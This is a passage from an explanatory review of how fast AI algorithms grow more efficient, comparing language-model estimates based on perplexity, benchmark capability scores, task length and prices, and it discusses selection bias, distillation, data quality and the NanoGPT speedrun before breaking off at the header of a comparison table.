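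He also offers some evidence that the real bias is upward. In experiments that vary the quantity of data but keep the algorithm fixed, so that selection can't affect the result, β is about 0.37, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 0.04. If their b is right and β should be nine times as large, their growth rate is nine times too high. An eight-month doubling time would become 72 months, and the annual gain would fall from 2.8-fold to 1.12-fold.

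Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and there are good reasons to doubt that selection explains the whole gap. By his formulas, it could do so only if q were −0.89, which would inflate b as well as shrink β. With b estimated at 0.036, true progress would then be positive only if training sets had grown by less than about 12% a year, and those of leading language models grew much faster. The two values of β also measure different things, because the experimental value describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove, while Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no irreducible loss. Leaving out a real irreducible loss would shrink b and β in about the same proportion, so the ratio between them would change little. Ho and colleagues also suggest that the gap arises because most of their models lie in a range of computation where scaling laws with quite different exponents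 have similar slopes.

Ho has since accepted the central criticism. In the 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, he says it is clearly false that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at a given time, and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code, but correcting it barely changed the results. Ho still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because studies using different methods all find fast progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, reports higher but broadly consistent rates. But those studies also rely on models that developers chose to train, so they could share the same bias, which makes their agreement weaker support than it seems. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign algorithms or computation at random, or using data on events that changed how much computation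 developers used without changing their algorithms. A delayed chip delivery might be one such event.

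## Newer language model estimates: capability scores and prices

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the efficiency gain for language models at about 3-fold to almost 60-fold a year. The lowest are based on falling prices and on the length of the tasks models can complete. The highest are based on which models reached each benchmark score with the least training computation. All have wide ranges, and the figures experts quote most often, from 4-fold to 20-fold, are judgements.

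### From perplexity to capability scores

The eight-month halving time from the perplexity study covers only pre-training. Developers now put much of their effort into later training, which can greatly improve a model's answers without improving its perplexity. Newer studies therefore score models on tasks instead.

No single benchmark works for long. The first GPT model and its much better successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The recent models o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older language test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore puts 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model with capability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, has

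expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 2.5, and α is 2 for both. A model with a capability of 1 scores 50% on the first and 5% on the second, while a model with a capability of 2 scores 88% and 27%. Models that took both tests show how much harder the second one is. The fit can then compare a model that took only the first test with one that took only the second.

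The researchers fitted a capability scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models. GPT-4 (2023) is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 (2025) is at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year from more computation and better methods combined.

### Separating methods from computation

To isolate the contribution of better methods, the researchers assume that C = k × ln F + b, where F is training computation and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Their main estimate has two steps:

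1. Find k from families of models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes. Within a family b is constant, so the rise in capability comes from computation alone. Three of Meta's Llama families, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168.
2. Use k to calculate b for other models. Among the most capable ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from computation would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much each year.

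The first step avoids a weakness of the perplexity study, which had to separate the effects of time and computation statistically. But this step relies on only 12 models, and small changes in k greatly change the estimated gain. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives a 4-fold gain a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a 20-fold gain. Across the three families, the 95% intervals run from 1-fold to 50-fold. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

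They also tried a simple regression of capability on computation and release date, which gave 20-fold a year (95% interval 7 to 40). As in the perplexity study, the effects of these two variables are hard to separate because they rose together. When they instead took k from all the models at once, the gain was only 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5). That figure is probably too low, because models with more computation also tended to have better algorithms, so this method attributes some of the algorithms' effect to computation.

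### Drawing a line through the most efficient models

A more direct method measures catch-up progress and doesn't need k. The researcher chooses a score, finds the first model to reach it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less computation than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly gain. Here is an invented case with four models:

| Release | Training computation (FLOP) | Base-10 logarithm |
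|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 10^25 | 25.0 |
| Month 6 | 4 × 10^24 | 24.6 |
| Month 12 | 10^24 | 24.0 |
| Month 18 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 23.8 |

The best-fitting line falls by 0.84 a year, which is a 6.9-fold gain a year (10^0.84). A model released in month 9 with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would not count, because an earlier model had needed less. With so few points, each one has a large effect. If the last model had really used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the gain would be 14-fold.

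*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes this method as a check. Across ten overlapping capability ranges, the method gave gains of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The researchers call it quite unreliable.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, based his main estimate on scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's estimates of training computation for models released from March 2023 to September 2025. He fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The median line gives a 16-fold gain a year. His headline figure is an average of the slopes, using weights he chose by judgement. It is 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60.

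Much of the difference between 16 and 57 comes from the line for a score of 45, where the computation needed fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year. Without that line, the same weighted average would be about 25-fold.

The line at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the computation. The two developers had already been using methods of different efficiency, but if the tenfold difference is treated as one week's progress, it compounds to 10^52-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a similar example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computation, which compounds to 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year.

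Adding more models to a line reduces the effect of such pairs, but a line that covers only a few months can still be far too steep. Even without Grok 3, the models on Scher's line at 45 all came out within seven months, and the line implies a gain of about 3,000-fold a year.

Scher's figure changed as he checked the data. Early versions gave results such as 200-fold because Epoch AI's database had wrong computation figures for a couple of models. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, published the summary in December 2025 with 60-fold in the title and a range of 16- to 60-fold in the text. A reader objected that the result depended on two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher removed both, and the weighted average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader withdrew the objection but still preferred the median, which is the better summary here because one extreme line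 has little effect on it.

Scher also warns that catch-up progress may be faster or slower than progress at the frontier. It may be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's output. It could be slower if old methods would have needed enormous amounts of computation to reach today's best results, because catch-up measurements would not detect that very large gain at the frontier.

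### Task length as the measure of capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their calculation resembles the two-step method above. They first estimated how the time horizon grows with training computation when the algorithms stay the same, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A 1% increase in computation lengthened the horizon by about 0.45%. The yearly gain follows from rounded inputs:

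1. A doubling every seven months is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year.
2. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, the rate at which effective compute must have grown.
3. If actual computation grew 4-fold a year, its logarithmic rate was 1.39. The remaining 1.23 is a gain of e^1.23, or 3.4-fold, from better methods.

Their own data give an estimate of 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. This estimate again rests on only two model families. If the 0.454 were 0.35, the same calculation would give 7.4-fold. They also inferred most of these families' time horizons from other benchmarks, and METR tested the Llama models directly but less carefully than usual.

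### Working back from prices

Efficiency gains should also make models cheaper to run. Scher found that the price per token for a given score fell about 82-fold a year. But reasoning models can be cheap per token but produce far more tokens, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the lowest available prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell only 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models.

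Prices can also fall because of competition or cheaper hardware. The researchers removed both, here for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

1. They kept only open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, so competition should already hold prices close to costs. The price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year.
2. They assumed that hardware costs fell by 30% a year, which is a gain of 1/0.7, or 1.43-fold.
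3. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a gain of 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8).

A mathematics benchmark gave almost the same result, 3.3-fold. The hardware step may contain a small error. The cited source appears to report a 30% (1.3-fold) rise in performance per dollar, and using that figure would raise the 3.2-fold estimate to 3.5-fold.

The choice of models affects the result much more. These figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed fall in hardware costs, so the same calculation would show efficiency getting worse. Gundlach and colleagues argue that buyers choose the best-value models and that developers of the others may have had different aims, such as speed. That is a good reason to prefer the restricted set, but the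 result then applies only to the best-value models. The rate also varies with the score. Across all developers' models, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

The price estimate also concerns the computation needed to run a model, while the others concern the computation needed to train one. A developer can reduce the computation needed to run a model by training a smaller one on more data, even if this takes more training computation.

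### What pushes the estimates up or down

| Study and method | Computation measured | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main model | Training | 6 | 1–50, across model families |
| The same, regression | Training | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| The same, direct observation | Training | 10 | 2–400, across capability levels |
| Scher, median line | Training | 16 | 2–30,000, across capability levels |
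| Scher, weighted average | Training | 57 | The same lines |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training | 3.5 | 1.9–37 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Running | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |

Much of the training computation in these studies is guessed, since many developers don't publish it. The errors don't cancel out when a researcher looks for the most efficient models, because a model with too low a guess looks efficient and ends up on the line, while one with too high a guess is usually left off. There is also no good computation estimate for OpenAI's o1, which would have reached Grok 3's level first, perhaps with less computation. Including it might have made that line less steep.

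Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, can make a model look far more efficient than it is. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model BERT and took 3% as much computation to train. That is a 33-fold gain if BERT's own training is left out. But DistilBERT was trained on BERT's output, so the two together took 103% of BERT's computation. Distillation saves computation for a developer who already has the larger model, but it doesn't help anyone reach a capability for the first time.

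Whether to count distilled models therefore depends on the question. Scher includes them because anyone trying to catch up can usually learn from existing models. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes them, but some probably remain because developers often don't disclose distillation. Including the known distilled models changed the estimate only slightly, to about 5-fold a year.

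Most computation figures also leave out post-training. If a new model owes its score to long reasoning training, the improvement therefore appears to have needed no extra computation. Scher believes post-training used less than 10% as much computation as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, though he names Grok 4 as an exception. The bias will grow if developers use a larger share of their computation for post-training.

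Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with an eleventh of the training computation, a reduction of about 47-fold a year. But it generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older model, and he estimates that it cost $38 to test, against $3.40. The higher cost of use offset part of the saving in training. The price study includes the cost of use, which may be one reason its estimate is lower.

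Developers may also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the test used only 19 benchmarks, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. If an advantage of just 0.12 units had built up evenly over two years, removing it would cut the main estimate from about 6-fold to about 4-fold a year.

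### Best guesses and laboratory statements

In Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold improvement a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, once all training computation is counted. This is an informal judgment, and he suggests it could easily change. In his case study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates that gain at 2- to 5-fold a year, based on how scores rose with computation among OpenAI's earlier models.

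The studies behind Ho's guess may share a selection bias, and they also overlap in data and authorship. The studies by Scher and by Whitfill and colleagues, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training computation. Ho led both the perplexity study and the work on combined benchmarks.

Scher's best guess for catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher used his estimate to predict that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The reader who had criticised his method predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold gain, so they disagreed more about how much of the gain to call algorithmic progress than about its likely size.

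People at the AI companies have given lower figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Anthropic's safety policy has used 3-fold a year for post-training alone, which the company called an informal estimate and didn't explain. If pre-training also improved 3-fold a year and the two gains were independent, the total would be 9-fold, close to Ho's guess. The companies have their own training records, so these estimates may rest on better data than the public has, but outsiders can't check them.

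The latest figure, from October 2026, is lower still, at a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli pooled four published estimates to get it and made no new measurement of efficiency. The pool gives priority to the 3.2-fold estimate from prices, because Tadepalli's model requires the efficiency of running AI systems, while the other three estimates are based on training.

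## Why the machine learning rate depends on scale, baseline and data

Machine learning would have no single rate of algorithmic progress even if the records were perfect. In one set of experiments on language models, the estimated efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 1.3-fold a year for very small training runs and 2.1-fold a year for large ones. The rate also depends on which old method is the baseline and on whether better training data counts as a better algorithm.

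### Undoing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models with old and new methods to avoid the selection bias that may affect the other language model estimates. They wanted to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the perplexity study estimated for 2014 to 2023, though they give the period as 2012 to 2023.

The oldest method in the comparison is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a common design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so it tends to lose details from far back. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on every earlier token, and in training it can process a whole passage at once.

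The researchers started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They measured how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
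| A newer way of marking each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains by the gain from switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer gives a 21.7-fold improvement. But when the researchers compared the LSTM directly with the complete modern Transformer, the gain was only 7.9-fold. In another test they undid four changes at once, which should have caused a 3.55-fold loss but caused a 1.33-fold loss. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Undoing one improvement at a time therefore exaggerates what each one contributed. The size of the exaggeration is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted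 to many runs, while individual runs give 2.7.

The researchers also found that papers proposing a new method usually report larger gains than later independent tests show. Adding up published gains would therefore overstate progress in two ways.

Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other papers: twofold for mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token), threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small to explain 22,000.

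### How the gain grows with computation

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached with computation C:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The Transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as computation grows. The gain at any scale follows from the two curves:

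1. With 10^16 FLOP, the Transformer reaches a loss of 4.72. The LSTM needs about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to match it, so the gain is 14-fold.
2. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the researchers use as the scale of 2023, the Transformer reaches 2.71. The LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain is about 1,400-fold. The paper gives 1,309, and rounding in the published exponents probably explains the difference.

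Each tenfold increase in computation roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The later improvements to the Transformer, however, raised its exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093, so they save about the same proportion of computation at every scale tested.

The 1,309-fold gain also includes a change in how developers divide computation between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law that favoured larger models. With 100 times the computation, a developer following it would use about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla law of 2022, the developer would use about 8 times as many parameters and 12 times as much data. By the formula in the paper, switching to Chinchilla reduces the computation needed 2.6-fold at 10^16 FLOP, almost not at all near 10^19 and 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023.

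The total for 2023 therefore has three parts: 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla, and 2.6-fold from mixture of experts and the smaller changes. Together they make about 3,360-fold. A later analysis by Hans Gundlach, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, adds a figure for an intermediate scale. Spread over eleven years, the gains are:

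| Training computation (FLOP) | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | about 20 | 1.3 |
| 10^18 | 155 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,360 | 2.1 |

The first row seems to leave out the twofold gain from mixture of experts, which would raise the rate to about 1.4. Either way, someone training very small models gained no more from algorithms than from a doubling of hardware speed every two years. The gains from factoring methods and textbook algorithm families similarly depend on problem size.

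The 3,360-fold total is within a factor of about 6.5 of the perplexity study's 22,000-fold, but the two studies attribute the gain to different sources. The perplexity study credited the Transformer with only 9.6-fold, so their rough agreement on the total is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### How far the small runs can be trusted

The training runs reached roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in an exponent can change it greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.75- to 2.6-fold a year. When they kept the curves' coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The narrower range is more sensible, because the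 wider one includes curves that don't fit the measured losses.

The fitted exponents have errors of at most 0.001, but those small errors don't show whether the LSTMs trained as well as they could. Researchers spent years learning to scale up Transformers, while the paper reports very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Its experiments did tune the learning rate for each design, and a second LSTM layer made results worse at every size. But poor tuning can still make an algorithm look weak. The paper gives the example of plain gradient descent, which long seemed inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until other researchers nearly closed the gap with better settings. If better tuning steepened the LSTM's curve, much of the 352-fold gain would disappear.

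Earlier evidence on the exponents is mixed. The paper cites Droppo and Elibol, who found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech, and Bansal and colleagues, who found little difference between Transformers and a Transformer–LSTM hybrid on translation. The first version of the paper estimated the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the current estimate of 3,360. The claim that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs as computation grows is fairly well supported, but the current estimate of the total is accurate to perhaps an order of magnitude.

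The experiments also stop at methods from 2023. All the models trained on the same dataset, so the experiments can't show what better data contributed.

### Sixty-three per cent a year, or zero

When a gain depends on scale, the choice of reference algorithm can decide whether there was any progress at all. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes nothing else. Compared with a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the gain stays at about twofold, so the yearly rate is zero. Compared with an LSTM, the gain keeps growing, because larger Transformers are further ahead of LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues put that growth at about 63% a year. With their current exponents, this would happen if computation grew about 3.5-fold a year. The invented series below starts with a 1,000-fold advantage over the LSTM:

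| Year | Relative computation | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 43 | 4,330 | 2 |

Measured against the LSTM, efficiency rises 4.3-fold over these three years, even though nobody invents anything. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes finds it very confusing to call this algorithmic progress. He thinks this effect accounts for most of the perplexity study's eight-month halving time. He roughly estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer, amount to a less than tenfold gain, or about 30% a year.

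Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The LSTM column shows how much computation the world would need today if nobody had invented the Transformer. Using it to forecast how much next year's research will add would be a mistake. If computation stopped growing, the gain over the LSTM would stop growing too, until someone found a better method. Comparing with the best method from a year or two earlier avoids most of this problem, though it may miss an idea whose benefit appears only at larger scales.

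### Better algorithms or better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which uses practically the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks in benchmarks. Developers also spend heavily on data. He estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-labelled training data, each take in about $1 billion a year, mostly from AI laboratories.

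The example is suggestive, but it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of more computation. A larger dataset usually means more training computation, which is not an efficiency gain. As a cleaner test, Millidge proposed training an old and a new recipe, each on old and new data, with the same computation each time.

An experiment published in September 2026, which Gundlach and colleagues cite in their current version, came close to this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one openly published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered collection of web pages. The researchers trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten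 fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset resembled that text.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the six years, or 1.51-fold a year, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold a year. The experimenters describe this as 3.24 times as much progress from data as from recipes, which is the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, where gains add up, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

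When the experimenters changed the recipe and the data together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44-fold, so the gains overlap, as they did in the component tests. The experimenters nevertheless describe the two sources as mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That figure applies to benchmark points at a single budget, not to computation, so it doesn't justify multiplying the two gains.

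The result supports Millidge for small models and easy benchmarks, but it may not hold more widely:

- The models were tiny by current standards. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones.
- GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the recipe gain leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues measured.
- Many newer methods exist mainly to keep very large training runs stable or to fit them into memory, and a small run doesn't need them.
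- The benchmarks favour some kinds of text. A dataset called the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, scored much worse than the older OpenWebText.

It is also unclear which gains come from better data rather than better algorithms. Gundlach points to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who matched the largest GPT-2 model on a test of common sense using fewer than 30 billion tokens, whereas the original apparently took about 100 billion. But GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text about ten times, while Karpathy's model was trained on better text once. Some of that three- to fourfold saving came from using data sensibly, which is arguably an algorithmic improvement. Gundlach guesses that better text, with the amount held fixed, gave a two- to fourfold gain over the period.

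Karpathy's nanochat, a program that trains a small chatbot, offers another rough check. It matches GPT-2's scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this could be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from faster code and 8-fold from better data. The 5-fold gain from learning methods is about 1.26-fold a year, close to the 1.24-fold measured for recipes. But he chose the four numbers to fit the total, so this shows only that such a split is possible.

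Whether to include data depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer predicting the cost of a given capability should include it, while someone comparing machine learning with linear programming has reason to leave it out, or at least report it separately.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The rules fix the dataset, the target loss (3.28) and the hardware (eight H100 graphics processors). The main track uses a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Karpathy's original program took the equivalent of 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) reports a record of 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. In June 2026 the record fell from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Backlist (2026), a site that collects social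 media posts.

The record shows how much the choice of period matters:

| Period | Gain | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 15-fold in time | 58 |
| January 2025 to June 2026 | 2.3-fold in time | 1.8 |
| May 2024 to June 2026 | 35-fold in time | 5.5 |
| 2019 to 2026 | about 30-fold in computation | 1.6 |

The rate in the first row mostly reflects catching up with known techniques. METR (2026) classified 77 records up to March 2026 and found that only one of the first 20 introduced an original idea, a training method called Muon, while the other 19 imported or adapted known techniques. The speedup by March 2026 was 31-fold, to which imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0 and new ideas a factor of 1.6. A contest that starts from an outdated program will show very fast progress until its entrants have applied the techniques already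 known elsewhere.

The last row corrects for this. Karpathy's program reproduced a model from 2019, so Gundlach spreads the saving in computation over seven years and gets 1.61-fold a year. He calls this suspiciously close to the 1.58-fold he interpolates from his group's experiments at 10^18 FLOP. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 1.58 includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, while the speedrun began with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77-fold. He suspects that the experiments missed some improvements and that some speedrun tricks work only in the contest.

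### Fewer training steps or faster code

A training record can be broken because training needs fewer operations or because the same operations run faster. The FLOP-based studies count only a cut in operations as a gain. Gundlach had AI models estimate the operations behind each record and concluded that almost all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations, with everything else contributing about 1.1-fold. That 1.1-fold estimate looks low, because METR credits a single record that adopted a ready-made software library with a 30% speedup, and Byrnes cites a 9% speedup from a software upgrade. The estimate could still be right, since the library may also have saved operations and other changes may have made each operation slower.

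Faster code probably mattered more before 2024, because Karpathy's program was already highly optimised. Gundlach estimates a gain of about 2.25-fold from code between 2019 and 2024, based on the cost of training GPT-2, but his inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four. METR reports a much larger estimate by Parker Whitfill, who puts the total speedup since 2019 at 707-fold on fixed hardware, with the number of operations needed falling about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. If both figures cover the same seven years, faster code contributed a speedup of roughly 17- to 26-fold. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of hardware, because Whitfill's figure includes gains from lower-precision arithmetic, which modern chips do especially fast, so old code looks very slow on them.

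Counting training steps is another way to exclude the effect of faster code. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes a newer track of the contest that fixes the model and the data and has contestants improve the optimizer, the method that adjusts the parameters. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares AI agents on this track. The percentages it reports imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600, only a 1.27-fold gain. The best agent needed 2,726 steps.

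Fewer steps don't always mean proportionately less time. When METR had AI agents work on the main track, one cut the planned steps by 4%, from 1,450 to 1,390, but the estimated time fell by only 0.6 to 0.8%. The agent also gave a larger share of the steps to the final stage, which trains on longer stretches of text, and those steps probably take more computation.

Some of the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models. Developers have used Muon in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models, and the contest's methods save nearly as much on a model of 1.5 billion parameters as on the small one. Other gains are specific to the contest. The two best agents in METR's tests both proposed tricks tied to the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network just before reaching it, and the contest's maintainer judged these too brittle to accept. The speedrun is good evidence that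 small models can still become much cheaper to train. As a measure of progress in the largest models, it misses any method whose benefit appears only at scale and includes some tricks that would not help those models.

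## Putting the rates on one scale

In the same units, algorithms for language models improve about 2.8-fold a year by the central estimate, faster than those in any older field, where the rates range from 1.1- to 2.0-fold. Language models still lead when different years are used for linear programming. Their lead shrinks to a tie or disappears at the low end of the machine learning intervals, for small training runs, and in small-scale tests that leave out better training data.

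### The published chart

A chart in the 2024 preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares the paper's estimated doubling time with estimates from other fields. Dots mark central estimates or ranges, triangles mark doubling times for problems of different sizes, and a dashed line marks Moore's law at two years. The estimates rest on very different kinds of evidence.

- Linear programming: the paper cites Bixby for a speedup of over 1,000-fold between 1988 and 1995. That would be 1,000^(1/7), or 2.7-fold a year, almost the same as for language models. Koch and colleagues report a thousandfold gain from Bixby's work for 1987 to 2001, which is only 1.6-fold a year.
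- Newer solvers: this entry is a range, and its ends are two types of problem, so it isn't an error interval. The caption calls them integer and mixed-integer programs, but the gains in the text, 9-fold and 50-fold, are for linear and mixed-integer programs.
- SAT: the time leap challenge ended in a near tie in problems solved, so any doubling time on the chart must be an inference from hardware speed.
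- Chess: the paper's review of earlier work describes no chess study. The rate over 25 years could be anything from 1.1- to 2.1-fold, depending on the level of play.
- Algorithm families: the triangles cover inputs from a thousand to a billion items. The text says that 30 to 43% of families outpaced hardware at a million items, but Sherry and Thompson's 43% is for a billion.
- Image classifiers: the nine-month halving time comes from a curve fitted to published results, with a wide interval.
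- Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error: the paper cites Dorner (2021) for doubling times of 5 to 18 months, or 1.6- to 5.3-fold a year. Dorner measured sample efficiency, the number of steps in a game or simulation that a program needs in order to learn. A method can need fewer steps and still use more computation, so this entry doesn't belong on the same scale.

The paper says that progress in the older fields often amounts to a doubling every one to two years. Most of the recent measurements show slower progress. Linear programming solvers took over six years to double in speed after 2001, and the median textbook problem takes five.

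The description that best fits the evidence is in the paper's results section, which calls progress in language models comparable to that in other fields and "perhaps on the faster end". The discussion section makes a stronger claim, placing language models among the fastest-advancing fields, and Epoch AI's summary says they are improving faster than other software domains.

### A common table

The annual factors in the table come from calculations like these:

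- One linear program, 43,000-fold in 15 years: 43,000^(1/15) = 2.04
- Mixed-integer programs, 50-fold in about 20 years: 50^(1/20) = 1.22
- Image classifiers, 44-fold in 7 years: 44^(1/7) = 1.72
- Image classifiers, halving every 9 months: 2^(12/9) = 2.52
- Language models, halving every 8 months: 2^(12/8) = 2.83

In the table below, only the ranges marked 90% or 95% are statistical intervals. The others show how much the rate changes when a researcher varies one assumption.

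| Field and study | Period | Held fixed | Total gain | Annual factor | Doubling time (months) | Range of annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
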